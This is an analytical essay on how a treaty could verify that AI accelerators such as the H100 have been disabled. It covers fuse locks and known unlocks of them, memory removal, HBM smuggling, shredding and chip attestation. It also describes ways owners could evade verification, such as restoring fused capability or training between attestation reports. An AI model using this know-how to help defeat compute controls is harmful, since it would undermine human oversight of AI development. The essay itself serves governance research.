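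In November an engineer known as Kate went further by altering the hardware. Ernicke reports that she tested ten 8-gigabyte cards and got all 80 gigabytes working on nine of them and 64 on the tenth. This memory was already inside the package. She also switched on more computing blocks, raising the number by about 80 per cent from when Nvidia sold the card. That would be roughly 126 of the die's 128, more than an A100 uses. Ten cards are too few to show that every CMP 170HX has this much working hardware, but these clearly had far more than Nvidia let their owners use.

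This is the most relevant case for AI chips, and it is evidence against relying on blown fuses. The fuses stayed blown, but people found ways to stop them from controlling the chip. Kate's changes were permanent too. So although nobody can un-blow a fuse, someone may still be able to restore the capability.

The five years are not much reassurance either, because for most of that time few people had a strong reason to unlock an obsolete mining card. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia crypto mining GPUs hacked to restore locked-away VRAM* gives the card's price as $250, and resale prices passed $1,000 once the software tool appeared. A government with thousands of disabled accelerators would have more money, more staff and a better reason to look for flaws, and it might keep quiet about any it found.

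The hardware method takes one to 48 hours a card, according to Ernicke, and a mistake can ruin the card. The parts are cheap, as the title of *An $8 Hack Unleashes 80GB On NVIDIA's 8GB Mining GPU* (Leong 2026) suggests. If a similar method worked on disabled H100s and took 24 hours on average, 50 workbenches running day and night could restore 50 chips a day. At that rate, the owner in the earlier illustration could exceed the draft treaty's training limit almost eightfold within 60 days, and a software method would be faster.

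Flaws of this kind also affect every chip of the same design. If someone discovered a flaw in the H100's fuse logic five years into a treaty, every H100 disabled by setting fuses would immediately become suspect, including those that inspectors had already removed from the count. Restoring B-1s, by contrast, required a crew to repeat the work on each aircraft.

AMD sold some four-core dies from its 2009 Phenom II line as two-core or three-core processors, and owners found that they could switch the disabled cores back on in many of them. Other chips became unstable when owners tried this, because AMD had disabled those cores for being faulty. The defects kept cores out of use more reliably than AMD's settings did, but working accelerators disabled under a treaty would have no such defects.

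Nvidia made the A800 for China by slowing the A100's dedicated links from 600 gigabytes a second to 400, and later gave the H800 the same 400-gigabyte speed. Lynskey's *NVIDIA GPU Architectures Series* lists the H800 with 132 active blocks, the same number as the H100. Nvidia does not appear to have explained publicly whether fuses, firmware or something else enforces the slower speed.

There is no well-documented case of anyone restoring the links on either chip. That may mean the restriction is strong, but a Chinese company that had restored them would have good reason to say nothing. There was also less incentive to restore the links than to modify the mining card, because DeepSeek had managed with the slower links, while the card's owners could gain ten times the memory.

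### What a retirement fuse would need

A manufacturer could design a "retirement fuse" specifically to remove an accelerator from a treaty count. The failures of the commercial locks suggest how this fuse would have to differ from them.

Fuses that retire a chip should cut connections that its computing blocks need, rather than store an instruction to leave the blocks off. A flaw in the start-up logic would then not bring back any of the blocks. Designers could also put several of these links in each block. With ten links in each of 92 blocks, fully restoring a chip would require 920 repairs under layers of microscopic wiring, and each additional chip would need the same work. If the chip also stored its retired status as a setting, the logic should treat any unclear reading as "retired", and no firmware update or later fuse should be able to override that status.

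Inspectors would need a way to check the fuse without relying on the chip's own report. The manufacturer could connect some of the fuse's links to contacts on the outside of the package, and an inspector could then measure their resistance with a meter. A few hundred ohms would mean a link was intact, and millions of ohms would mean it was broken. These would have to be the same links that the computing blocks depend on. Otherwise, an owner could blow the links connected to the contacts and leave the blocks untouched. The laboratory could cut open a few sample chips to confirm that the contacts led where the manufacturer said they did. Nvidia would have to reveal the layout of the fuse circuits and their connections, but could keep most of the die's design secret.

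The fuse must also be hard to blow accidentally or maliciously, because attackers might want to use a signal that permanently disables accelerators against a data centre. Petrie and Aarne, who propose hardware for enforcing AI rules on working chips, want outsiders to be able to check their system for hidden controls, and want it to give few false alarms. A retirement fuse could reduce this risk by drawing its programming current through a contact that ordinary servers leave unconnected. Someone would then have to remove the accelerator and put it in special equipment to blow the fuse, and inspectors could watch this happen.

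Even a careful design would need testing by people trying to defeat it. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) conclude in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* that governance features in AI hardware will need strong protection against tampering, possibly by states, and list this as an unsolved research problem. A retirement fuse has an easier task than most of the mechanisms they discuss, because it only has to stay broken and does not have to protect a secret or keep making decisions while the chip works.

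### Why chips already sold are harder

Nobody can add new wiring to a finished die. Petrie and Aarne estimate that building new governance hardware into all the leading accelerator designs might take one to four years. Older chips would then remain useful for the most advanced AI work for another 2.7 to 3.9 years, making the total 3.7 to 7.9 years. A retirement fuse might reach the market sooner because it is simpler than their proposal, but the older chips would take just as long to become obsolete for that work. In the meantime, an owner would most want to retire these older chips.

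For an H100, the best available version would be a setting fuse. Nvidia could perhaps blow more fuses to switch off more blocks, if the design has suitable fuses left and still allows anyone to program them after sale, but it has not published enough for outsiders to know. The H100 is a newer design than the CMP 170HX and may not share its flaws, but the other side would have to take Nvidia's word for that or rely on its own attempts to break the chip.

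New firmware would be quicker to install. Petrie and Aarne suggest that it might make existing accelerators stop working unless a manufacturer or regulator periodically renews their authorisation. This would address one weakness of the New START conversions, which became harder to trust when inspections stopped, because the chips would stop working if the renewals ended. But someone would have to keep issuing authorisations and checking that no owner had found a way around them. A chip supervised this way could be allowed to do limited work, but there would be little case for taking it out of the count because it would still have its counted capability.

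## Can removed memory, severed links or physical destruction show it?

Inspectors can see physical changes, but some are much easier for an owner to undo than others. A technician can reconnect a cable in minutes. Putting high-bandwidth memory back into an H100 is far harder, and the memory was scarce in late 2026, but the owner would still have the removed parts unless the treaty said what must happen to them. Nobody can restore a shredded chip, so it is also worth almost nothing to its owner.

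| Change | What the chip loses | What remains | What an inspector sees | What restoration takes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Removing cables or link connectors | Fast exchange with other chips | Full computing rate and memory | Missing cables or parts | Spare parts and a technician |
| Removing all the memory | Nearly all practical AI work | A working computing die | Empty positions beside the die; X-rays show leftover solder | New memory and precise bonding equipment |
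| Drilling through the die and interposer | All function | Perhaps some sound memory | A hole | No known method |
| Shredding the package | All function | Scrap metal | Fragments | Impossible |

### Unplugging chips and cutting links

The mildest change is to take accelerators out of their servers. Scher and Thiergart point out that chips stacked on a table are plainly not running, because they need racks, cooling and network equipment. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain AI, treats switching off or disconnecting chips under inspection as a last resort for states that don't trust other forms of monitoring. The owner gives up everything the chips could earn in the meantime. Because the owner can put them back at any time, removal might suit a temporary freeze but doesn't justify dropping the chips from the count.

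An owner that wanted to keep using its H100s could remove only their fast links. In a typical server, eight H100s plug into a shared baseboard, where switch chips carry the traffic between them. If the owner removed the switch chips, each H100 would keep its full computing rate and its 80 gigabytes of memory. An inspector could easily see the gaps on the board. But the H100s themselves would be unchanged, and Lenovo's server manual, *The H100/H200 GPU Model components*, lists the baseboard as a part that a trained technician can replace.

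Breaking the link contacts on each H100 module would at least mark the right item, but repairers can fix that too. Ekoi's *Datacenter GPU Repair*, an undated advertisement for a service in Japan, offers to fix bent pins and lifted contacts on these connectors.

Permanently damaging the dedicated links would still leave the general-purpose connection to the host computer, which the chip needs to receive any work. That connection carries about 64 gigabytes a second in each direction, so sending out 140 gigabytes of corrections for a 70-billion-parameter model would take a little over two seconds. Nvidia sells some accelerators without dedicated links, such as the L40S, and markets them for training as well as for running models.

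To prevent large training runs, inspectors would therefore have to control the network around the chips. Scher and Thiergart work through an example using Llama 3.1, a model from Meta with 405 billion parameters, and groups of 128 H100s. They calculate how much data would have to enter or leave each group:

| Use of the connection | Data per second, each way |
|---|---|
| Ordinary shared training | 131 gigabytes |
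| Training adapted to slow connections | 13.1 megabytes |
| Running the model on text | 85 kilobytes |
| Their suggested limit | 125 kilobytes |

Ordinary training transfers about 1.5 million times as much data as running the model does. Training can be adapted to transfer only about 150 times as much if the chips compress their corrections to the model a hundredfold and exchange them a hundred times less often. Researchers have demonstrated these savings only separately, on fairly small models or in fine-tuning (further training of a finished model), so the figure of 150 assumes that they can be combined. The suggested limit would still slow the adapted training about a hundredfold.

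The limit would also make loading the model onto the chips take about 75 days. Scher and Thiergart therefore propose equipment that allows an occasional fast transfer, perhaps every 48 hours. Inspectors and cameras would have to confirm that nobody used the fast setting for training, reconnected a cable or hid another communication device in the room. Scher and Thiergart offer their limit only as an illustration. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) calls limits of this kind contentious and finds no quantitative analysis of which threshold would stop frontier training without blocking legitimate scientific computing.

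A connection that someone must reopen every two days has not been severed. Such limits could help inspectors supervise a data centre, but they don't justify taking its chips off the register.

### Why memory does not simply unplug

An H100's memory is part of a package that is assembled once, in a factory, and not meant to be reopened. The chip has no memory socket like the one in an ordinary computer, where anyone can pull out a memory stick and push it back in.

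Each of its five working memory stacks holds 16 gigabytes. Tom's Hardware's *Third Chinese company begins HBM memory production for AI processors* describes a stack as thin memory dies on top of a base die. According to SemiAnalysis' *Scaling the Memory Wall*, manufacturers connect the dies by etching vertical holes through the silicon, filling them with metal and putting tiny solder bumps on both faces of each die except the top one. The top die needs bumps on only one face and no holes, because nothing sits above it.

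The packaging company then solders the finished stack to the interposer beside the computing die, using thousands of bumps less than a tenth of a millimetre apart. Epoxy fills the gaps and hardens. To take a stack off, a technician must soften the epoxy and melt the solder without warping the thin silicon or disturbing the computing die a few millimetres away. Attaching a new stack requires cleaning every contact, lining up the stack almost perfectly, melting all the bumps evenly and sealing the joint again.

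Gaming graphics cards are much easier to work on. Their memory chips sit on the circuit board around the processor, each in its own package with fewer than 200 widely spaced connections. Chinese workshops have doubled the memory of Nvidia's RTX 4090 card from 24 to 48 gigabytes by moving its processor to a new board with memory on both sides. The Hungarian technology site HardverFokusz.hu reports in *Kína trükkös módszerrel kerüli meg a HBM-tilalmat* (2026) that Chinese companies also strip the newer RTX 5090 and build its processor and memory into AI accelerators. Missing memory would therefore be very weak evidence that a graphics card had lost its counted capability.

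### What an H100 can do without its memory

Removing a chip's memory does not change its advertised computing rate. An H100 with no memory would still have a total processing performance (TPP) of about 15,800 on paper, so a treaty that counted only TPP would need a separate rule for chips without memory.

In practice, the arithmetic circuits would have almost no data to work on. The H100's computing die holds only about 50 megabytes, less than a thousandth of what a 70-billion-parameter model needs at one byte per parameter. Even if the chip could fetch the rest from its host computer, generating each token for a single user would take more than a second, about 50 times as long as on a complete H100. The firmware might not start a chip whose memory has been removed.

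A stripped H100 would therefore pass the function test, but it would also be useless for the lighter work that made conversion attractive, so an owner might prefer to leave one memory stack in place. With 16 gigabytes, the chip could run a model of up to about 14 billion parameters and do some scientific computing, but it could also help train large models. Training a 70-billion-parameter model takes 1,120 gigabytes, which would fill 70 of these reduced chips instead of 14 complete ones. An owner with 10,000 reduced chips could easily spare 70, though each would read its memory at only a fifth of the original speed.

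An inspector could check the removal by taking off the cooler and any lid, then counting the memory stacks beside the die. An X-ray would help to tell a real stack from blank silicon without destroying the sample, because metal bumps and filled holes show up in the image. Analysts already do similar work on commercial products. TechInsights' *Samsung K4C6E1K6MB 3rd Gen. 16Gb HBM2E DRAM Memory Floorplan Analysis* studied memory from an Intel server processor using optical and X-ray images, as well as cross-sections, which destroy the sample.

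The inspector would also need to know how much memory the chip originally had, which the product name does not reliably show. According to Lockwood, a supercomputing specialist, the European supercomputers Alps and Leonardo use versions of the A100 with 96 and 64 gigabytes, while the standard models had 80 and 40. An owner of the 96-gigabyte version could remove one memory stack and claim that the chip had lost more memory than it really had lost.

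Locking the memory instead of removing it would not be enough, since people have unlocked CMP 170HX mining cards. Drilling through every memory stack might work better than removal, since it would leave no part to sell or reinstall. Nobody appears to have published a test of this on an H100.

### Memory recovered from finished packages

The best evidence that high-bandwidth memory can be removed and reused comes from smuggling. American rules restrict sales of this memory to China, but whether they restrict a package that combines memory with a processor depends mainly on the processor. *Huawei AI CloudMatrix 384* (Patel, Nishball and Xie, April 2025) describes how the Taiwanese company Faraday had Samsung memory packaged with a cheap processor and then shipped the packages to China, where buyers could melt the solder and recover the memory. Patel, Nishball and Xie suspected that the packages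 used weak, low-temperature solder to make this easy.

Faraday denied breaking the rules. Its president called recovering memory this way "impossible", according to TechRadar's *Smugglers are reportedly soldering top-tier HBM onto deliberately useless processors*.

Reporting by The Information in November 2026, summarised in *HBM smuggling* (Stan, 2026), made that denial harder to believe. Packaging firms in Taiwan, South Korea and Southeast Asia attach Samsung and SK Hynix memory to processors too weak to be useful in a data centre. Couriers carry the packages from Hong Kong into mainland China in luggage and car boots. Workshops there heat them until the solder softens, lift off the memory and throw away the processors. Many of the memory stacks crack or warp. TechRadar notes that the account depends heavily on anonymous dealers and gives no shipment volumes or failure rates.

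Restoring an H100 would be harder than what these workshops do, because the owner needs its computing die and interposer intact. The workshops can ruin the processor as long as the memory survives. The smugglers can also order packages that come apart easily, which Nvidia has no reason to make. But TechRadar reports that most of the recovered memory goes to customers of Huawei, the Chinese company that makes the Ascend accelerators, so somebody must be able to bond used memory stacks into new packages.

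The only direct evidence for the complete repair is Ekoi's advertisement, which offers to replace individual memory stacks in H100s and the newer H200s but gives no success rate. The rate matters because a stripped H100 needs five good stacks. If each replacement worked 80 per cent of the time, independently of the others, only about 33 per cent of the chips would get all five back at the first attempt. At 95 per cent, about 77 per cent would. An owner could still use many of the chips that fell short, since four stacks give a chip 64 gigabytes.

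### The trade in repairing banned chips

China also has an industry that repairs Nvidia accelerators the United States does not allow it to buy. BNN Bloomberg's *In China, repair demand for banned Nvidia AI chipsets booms* (2025), a Reuters report, describes around a dozen small firms. One repairs up to 500 chips a month, charges between $1,400 and $2,800 a chip, and has a test room with space for 256 servers. Another repairs up to 200 a month for about a tenth of the original price. The work includes fixing fans, circuit boards and memory faults. TechRadar's *Potentially tens of thousands of faulty Nvidia AI chips end up* extrapolates from these firms to a much larger total, but the volumes at the other firms are unknown.

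The two firms' combined capacity is 700 chips a month, or about 23 a day. In the earlier model, an owner who restored more than about six disabled H100s a day could exceed the draft treaty's training limit within 60 days. So if an ordinary repair shop could undo a mark, two small companies would be enough to defeat it. A government that planned ahead could train many more technicians.

The services that BNN Bloomberg lists do not include repairing a broken computing die or interposer. These shops would probably find it much harder to undo a mark that breaks silicon than one that only removes or damages parts of the board.

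The repair prices also support the rule in Scher and colleagues' draft that broken chips stay in the count, because an H100 that someone can repair for $2,800 is still worth most of its $31,000 price.

### What happens to the removed memory

Stripping 10,000 H100s would leave their owner with 50,000 memory stacks. At $4,000 each, the stacks would be worth $200 million, almost two-thirds of the 2025 price of the H100s. The $4,000 figure comes from a broker in Shenzhen, who told The Information that a single unit of HBM3E, a recent type of memory, had risen to about that price from several hundred dollars in a year. The H100's stacks would probably sell for less, because they would be used and are of a slightly older type, HBM3.

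Even much older memory is in demand. Chinese phone makers take memory from five- or six-year-old handsets, test it and solder it into new models, according to HardverFokusz.hu's *Régi memóriákat használnak fel kínai mobilokhoz* (2026).

Removing a part is convincing only when replacements are scarce or the other side can monitor the replacements. If the owner kept its 50,000 memory stacks in a storeroom, it would already have most of what it needed to restore the chips, and if it sold them, someone could build them into other accelerators. Russia distrusted the Trident conversions partly because the United States could put the missing equipment back.

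In 2026 new replacement memory was scarce, at least in China. CXMT, the leading Chinese memory maker, is aiming for a version of high-bandwidth memory (HBM) roughly three to four years behind those of SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron, according to AI Frontiers' *High-Bandwidth Memory*. No Chinese company yet makes HBM in volume, though Huawei is shipping it under its own name without identifying the manufacturer (Downing 2026, *China's memory giants have a record year as Huawei ships HBM*). Only 20 to 30 per cent of CXMT's HBM3E output is usable, according to HardverFokusz.hu. A treaty that relied on this shortage would weaken as Chinese production improved.

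Inspectors would have to account for memory stockpiled before the restrictions as well as new production. Patel and colleagues estimated that Huawei had accumulated 13 million stacks, enough for 1.6 million of its Ascend 910C accelerators. Much of this is probably an older type that would not work in an H100, and Huawei has presumably used a lot of it. Still, the number of stacks needed to restore 10,000 H100s is less than 0.4 per cent of that stockpile.

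Export controls offer a precedent for tracking the memory separately. The American rules cover stacks that Samsung and SK Hynix make in South Korea because both companies use American manufacturing equipment, according to CSIS's *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*. But the smugglers' decoy processors exploited the difference between the rules for loose memory and those for packaged memory. A treaty could avoid that gap by registering every stack wherever it is, or by requiring the owner to destroy removed stacks in front of inspectors. The draft by Scher and colleagues bans salvage and resale without permission, but the ban would not stop secret sales.

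### Damaging the package

START required owners to cut bombers apart away from their factory assembly joints. Solder joints are the equivalent in an accelerator. Pulling the package off its board or lifting the memory off the interposer separates parts that a factory joined, and someone with similar equipment may be able to rejoin them. A hole through the computing die and the interposer beneath it destroys the circuits and the wiring that connects them.

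An inspector could confirm the hole without a microscope or any knowledge of Nvidia's designs. At one chip a minute, a single drill could put holes in 10,000 H100s in about 167 hours. The serial number could stay on the package so that inspectors could match it to the register.

However, the memory stacks at the sides might survive, and a workshop could try to recover them, so the owner would have to drill those too. The package would then have no use beyond its materials. Damage on this scale is therefore elimination, and the owner gains little by keeping the remains instead of shredding them.

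### Shredding and its price

Standards for shredding electronics already exist, although they are meant to make stored data unrecoverable. The German standard DIN 66399, the basis of the international standard ISO/IEC 21964, allows pieces of up to 160 square millimetres at level E-3 and up to 30 at level E-4. Either level would break the H100's 814-square-millimetre die, but a memory stack covers only a little over 100 square millimetres and could pass through an E-3 shredder whole. A treaty that borrowed this standard should therefore require at least E-4.

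Scher and colleagues leave such details to an annex, but their draft requires an approved method, supervision and a destruction certificate for chips removed from the count. *Nuclear Arms Control Verification and Lessons for AI Treaties* (2023) suggests allowing data-centre chips only in declared factories, data centres, storage sites and elimination facilities, or in transit between them for a limited time. An owner would then have few opportunities to swap chips on the way to destruction.

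Inspectors would still need to know that they were destroying real, working H100s. Otherwise, an owner could shred dead chips from a repair shop under the serial numbers of good ones and keep the good ones. A speed test is enough here, so nobody would have to reveal the chip's design. Inspectors could run each chip at full speed, watch it go straight into the shredder and examine the fragments.

Destruction also remains convincing after inspections end, unlike the New START conversions. But the owner could replace a destroyed chip with a new one unless the treaty controlled production.

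The main objection to destroying chips is the cost, about $310 million for 10,000 H100s at the 2025 price, and newer chips cost more. According to BNN Bloomberg, a server with eight of Nvidia's B200 accelerators sold in China in July 2025 for more than 3 million yuan (about $420,000), or about $52,000 for each chip and its share of the server. Koopmanschap and Barten cite an estimate of 20.2 million frontier AI chips worldwide. If these were worth as much as H100s on average, destroying a tenth would cost more than $60 billion.

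Governments could compensate private owners. Scher and colleagues suggest that the United States might use its power to take private property, with payment, when it moves chips into monitored facilities, and it could presumably do the same for chips it had to destroy. But taxpayers would then bear the loss instead of the companies. Destruction would also leave a state without those chips to fall back on if the agreement collapsed. That would reassure the other side, but it would make joining less attractive, particularly for a government that expected its rivals to cheat.

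The loss is smaller for old or worn-out chips. Repairers told Reuters that Nvidia's accelerators generally run for two to five years before they need repair, so owners will regularly have some that are barely worth fixing. They might agree to shred those while looking for a way to convert newer ones, much as the United States destroyed older B-52s and converted newer ones.

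## Can a chip attest that it has lost its capability?

Owners would rather convert a newer accelerator than shred it, but the other side then needs to know how the converted chip is configured. Nvidia's data-centre chips can already produce attestations, which are signed reports of their identity and configuration. Nvidia developed these for customers who rent accelerators and want to confirm that the hardware is genuine and running approved firmware. The same method could help verify a chip that still works at reduced capability, but a chip that no longer works can't sign anything, so its owner would need other proof.

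### From a fused key to a signed report

Attestation uses digital signatures, which depend on a pair of related numbers called the private key and the public key. The private key makes the signature, and anyone with the public key can check it. If the private key never leaves the chip, nobody else can produce that chip's signatures. A certificate is a signed statement that a public key belongs to a particular device or company.

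*Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security analysis of Nvidia's accelerators, describes the process in detail:

1. At manufacture, Nvidia gives the chip a unique private key. On an H100 this key is burned into the fuses, and Nvidia keeps only the public key, which it uses to make the chip's certificate, according to NVIDIA.
2. When the chip starts, code that nobody can alter checks the next piece of firmware and loads it. The chip combines its fused secret with measurements of that firmware to create a second private key, which signs the reports. Different firmware would produce a different signing key.
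3. The verifier, a program that checks the chip, collects five certificates. These link the signing key to the chip's identity and then, through two intermediate certificates, to Nvidia's root certificate. The verifier uses its own copy of the root in case someone has tampered with the one supplied. It also asks an Nvidia server whether the company has revoked any of the others.
4. The verifier sends a new random number, and the chip includes it in the report. This stops the owner from presenting an old report as a new one.
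5. The chip signs and returns a report with 64 records. Each contains a hash, a short fingerprint that changes if the measured firmware or setting changes.
6. The verifier downloads Nvidia's reference values for the chip's driver and firmware versions and compares them with the report. A single mismatch means that the chip is not in the expected state.

### What a valid report proves

A valid report shows that someone with access to a genuine Nvidia key responded to the new challenge, and that the items Nvidia chose to measure had approved values. The chip measures only a selection of its registers and memory because measuring all of them would be impractical. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the result as a signed measurement of the software loaded at launch, which does not rule out later changes.

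*Unprivileged Topology Certificates for Cloud GPU Attestation* (2026) points out that the report also doesn't show where the chip is. An inspector might plug a cable into one server while the owner secretly forwards the challenge to an accelerator in another building. To prevent this, inspectors could put the chip on a bench, connect it to their own test computer and block all other connections.

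The verifier has to trust Nvidia to issue certificates only to real chips, publish honest reference values and keep its revocation records current. It also has to trust that Nvidia built a chip that won't sign false measurements.

Using another company's verifier may not reduce this dependence. Intel's verification service covers Nvidia accelerators, but Intel says the service forwards the accelerators' evidence to Nvidia and issues no result if Nvidia's service is unavailable. Inspectors could check reports offline instead, at the risk of relying on outdated revocation records.

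The owner's physical access to the chips is a more serious problem. Cloud customers mainly want protection from the company operating the server, but treaty inspectors would have to worry about an owner that could keep the chips in its own workshop for years. Petrie and Aarne noted in April 2025 that Nvidia did not claim its system was secure against sophisticated physical tampering. In 2025 researchers with physical access to servers extracted attestation keys, and Intel (2025) and AMD replied that their products were not meant to resist such attacks, according to SecurityWeek.

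### Reporting a reduced capability

Suppose an owner has switched off 92 of an H100's 132 working blocks. The chip can still sign a report, but today's reports would not tell an inspector about the change. NVIDIA's *GPU Claims* lists the information that a verifier can obtain, including:

- the chip's model and unique identifier;
- the driver and firmware versions;
- whether secure boot and debugging functions are on;
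- optionally, the chip's connections to the switches that link it to other accelerators.

The list has no field for computing rate, the number of working blocks or the amount of memory. A full H100 and one with 40 working blocks might therefore both pass.

Nvidia could add the missing information as a signed count of working blocks, which an inspector could compare directly with the treaty limit. The report could give the memory capacity, link speed and highest permitted clock speed in the same way. A hash would be more awkward, because it can show that two configurations are identical, but an inspector can't read the number of blocks from it. H100s leave the factory with different faulty blocks switched off, so two chips with 40 working blocks would often have different sets of 40. If the chip hashed the full pattern, Nvidia might need a separate reference value for almost every chip.

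These figures would be reliable only if the chip measured the right thing. On an unlocked CMP 170HX mining card, for example, a signed reading of the blown fuses would still show the original limit.

Replacing the firmware would be easier to detect than a hardware bypass, because it would change the signing key. A bypass might leave the firmware, the key and the fuse readings unchanged. Designers would have to measure the signals that reach each block, instead of the stored setting, to catch it. An owner might then try to interfere with the signals beyond the point of measurement.

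### When a chip does not respond

An H100 with a hole through its die can't respond to a challenge, and neither can one sitting unplugged on a shelf. A working H100 in a secret data centre won't respond either if inspectors can't reach its network. The lack of a response therefore gives inspectors no reason to favour the owner's claim that the chip was destroyed over the other two explanations.

A response can still expose a false declaration. If an owner declares a chip destroyed and it later signs a new challenge, inspectors know that it survived. Nvidia could check the requests its servers receive for chips that were declared destroyed. It could also revoke their certificates, so customers who require attestation would refuse to use them. But an owner running a secret project need not request attestation, and an H100 with a revoked certificate can still train a model with its confidential-computing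 features switched off.

A treaty could deal with this by continuing to count any chip that stops reporting until inspectors have seen what happened to it. START's rule for damaged bombers worked the same way. Inspectors would have some work even if owners were honest. If 1 per cent of 10,000 limited accelerators broke down each year, they would have to examine about two a week. The treaty would also need a grace period for network failures, because an outage at Nvidia could interrupt thousands of reports at once.

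### One record or many reports

Even an accurate report describes the chip only at the moment the report is made. If the limit is reversible, the owner could remove it an hour later. At the rate used earlier, 10,000 full H100s could complete the 10²⁴ operations allowed by the draft treaty in about 28 hours. Daily reports would give other states just enough time to interrupt a continuous run of that length, if they responded immediately. The owner could avoid detection by training between reports, then saving the progress and restoring the limit before each report was due.

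A counter could make this harder. The chip would add one to a protected total whenever it restarted or its settings changed, and include that total in each signed report. If two reports gave the same total, inspectors could conclude that the chip had recorded no restart or settings change between them. This would work only if the owner had not tampered with the counter or found a way to change the settings without triggering it.

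A permanently disabled chip needs a different procedure. Just before the chip is disabled, inspectors could connect their test computer, send a random number and save the signed response as a retirement record. They would then watch the technician blow the retirement fuse or drill through the package. The record would show that the chip was genuine and still working well enough to respond. It would also link the chip to an identity stored in the die, which is much harder to swap than a serial number on the lid. This would help stop an owner from presenting a broken chip as a working one.

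| | Retirement record | Repeated reports |
|---|---|---|
| When the chip signs | Once, just before inspectors disable it | At regular intervals or on request |
| What the signature establishes | The chip's identity and that it could still respond | The chip's identity and measured settings at that time |
| What still needs other evidence | That the disabling worked and is permanent | That nothing changed between reports |
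| What the chip needs afterwards | Nothing | Power, a connection and a secure key |
| If inspections end | The record survives | New assurance stops |

If the conversion leaves the chip partly working, inspectors can ask for a second report right afterwards. Two reports with the same chip identity, one showing 132 blocks and the next showing 40, would document the change. For a dead chip, inspectors would have to rely on what they saw the technician do and on later physical checks.

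Nvidia's commercial Fleet Intelligence service already issues repeated challenges. According to Nvidia, it checks accelerators daily or on demand and gives the operator a pass or fail for each one. This shows that frequent checks are practical for large fleets. But the service supports attestation only on Blackwell and Vera Rubin chips, not on Hopper, the generation that includes the H100. Older chips, which an owner might retire first, would need a separate system.

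### Protecting the chip between reports

Two papers from April 2025 propose extra hardware that would check what an accelerator does and prevent its owner from interfering with the checks. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) introduces the idea, called flexHEG for short, and a companion paper by Petrie and Aarne examines the engineering. The system's two main parts are a guarantee processor and a secure enclosure.

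The **guarantee processor** is a small computer that monitors the accelerator. Ideally, data entering and leaving the chip would pass through it. It could sign a statement that a training run used fewer than a certain number of operations without revealing the model or the exact total. It could also enforce a limit by stopping prohibited work. On a converted H100, the processor might cap communication with other servers and sign regular reports that the cap was still in place.

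The **enclosure** protects both the processor and the accelerator. Opening a tamper-evident enclosure leaves signs that an inspector can find. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an attempt to open it and erases the secret keys. It could also blow many small fuses to disable the accelerator permanently.

Petrie and Aarne think tamper evidence is enough when inspectors have access to the accelerators and don't need to prevent misuse immediately. For guarantees about future use, they want an enclosure that responds to tampering. If inspections stopped, as they did under New START, no inspector would see a broken seal, but this kind of enclosure could still disable the chip.

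Tamper-evident enclosures would probably be simpler to build, since they don't need a battery or a self-destruct mechanism. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting seals and cameras already used to monitor nuclear material. They acknowledge that people can apparently defeat some Cold War seals, but think it would be hard to defeat the seals on a large share of a data centre's accelerators without anyone noticing.

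They also consider making the enclosure part of the key. A conductive mesh in its walls would have slightly different electrical properties on each unit, and the device would generate its key from measurements of them. Cutting the mesh would change the measurements, so the device could no longer sign valid reports. This needs no battery, but generating the key might take seconds, which is too slow to stop some attacks. If the key protected firmware that the accelerator needed, one leaked copy of the firmware might let an owner unlock every chip.

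Existing security devices are somewhat encouraging. Petrie and Aarne found four with the highest rating under the American FIPS 140 standard, sold by IBM and a company called Private Machines. Nobody had publicly broken any of the four, although an older IBM device had failed. It was unclear how well they would hold up against a state. An enclosure for an accelerator would also have to let out far more heat than these devices do. A converted chip that used less power might be easier to enclose than a full H100, which draws 700 watts.

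Petrie and Aarne wanted the technology ready for large-scale use by 2027, in time for a major expansion of data centres. But they estimated that it would take 3.7 to 7.9 years to build it into new accelerators and for those chips to replace older ones in frontier AI work. Even if a manufacturer had begun in April 2025, that would put the replacement between the end of 2028 and early 2033.

Their faster option is to add the hardware to accelerators already in use. For example, a modified network adapter could act as a server's guarantee processor. Data passing directly between the server's eight H100s would bypass the adapter, so the enclosure might have to surround the whole server. Petrie and Aarne warn that an attacker may be able to disconnect added components more easily than circuits built into the chip.

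Petrie and colleagues are confident that some version of flexHEG is technically feasible. They say several technical problems remain, and early versions may have to compromise on security or support only simpler rules. A limit for converted chips could be relatively simple, but it would still need strong physical protection, because the owner might have years to defeat it.

### Trusting a rival's manufacturer

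If the United States converted 10,000 H100s and China checked them by attestation, China would have to trust an American company, as it would with a firmware limit. The company would say which chips were genuine and which settings were acceptable. Under pressure from Washington, Nvidia could issue certificates for chips that did not exist. Software could then send reports that appeared to come from 10,000 limited chips while the real ones worked elsewhere.

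If China converted its own H100s, the United States might be more willing to trust Nvidia, but China would worry about giving an American company more access to its computing. China's main cybersecurity regulator has already summoned Nvidia over verification functions, Tom's Hardware reports. Nvidia maintains that its accelerators contain no kill switches or backdoors and that its monitoring service is read-only and optional, but reporting under a treaty would be mandatory. If Huawei had to certify Chinese accelerators to American inspectors, the United States would have the similar problem of trusting a Chinese company.

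One partial remedy is to let several parties certify the same hardware. The separate security chips that NVIDIA calls external roots of trust do not allow this, because they support only Nvidia's attestation certificates (NVIDIA 2025). But NVIDIA's BlueField-3 network processor can also store customers' own certificate chains, according to the company's *Device Attestation and CoRIM-based Reference Measurement Sharing*. A future accelerator might therefore carry American and Chinese certificates that officials had installed together. Neither side could vouch for a nonexistent chip without the other's help, though both would still have to trust the circuits that measured the chip.

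Outsiders struggle to check those circuits because Nvidia keeps much of the design secret. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* reports a probe of about four million register positions on an H100 in confidential-computing mode. Most returned zero, but 1,042 returned other values. The researchers called on Nvidia to explain what these registers did and why they had to stay accessible. The scan didn't show that any of them were backdoors, but nobody outside Nvidia could rule that out without full documentation.

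Petrie and colleagues argue that jointly trusted hardware could replace a neutral inspector, because major powers would struggle to agree on an organisation with so much access. They want the complete flexHEG design to be open to outside auditors. Experts from each state could study the published plans, pick finished processors at random and scan them to check that they match the plans. A small guarantee processor would be much easier to examine this way than a full accelerator with 80 billion transistors, and Nvidia could keep more of its design private.

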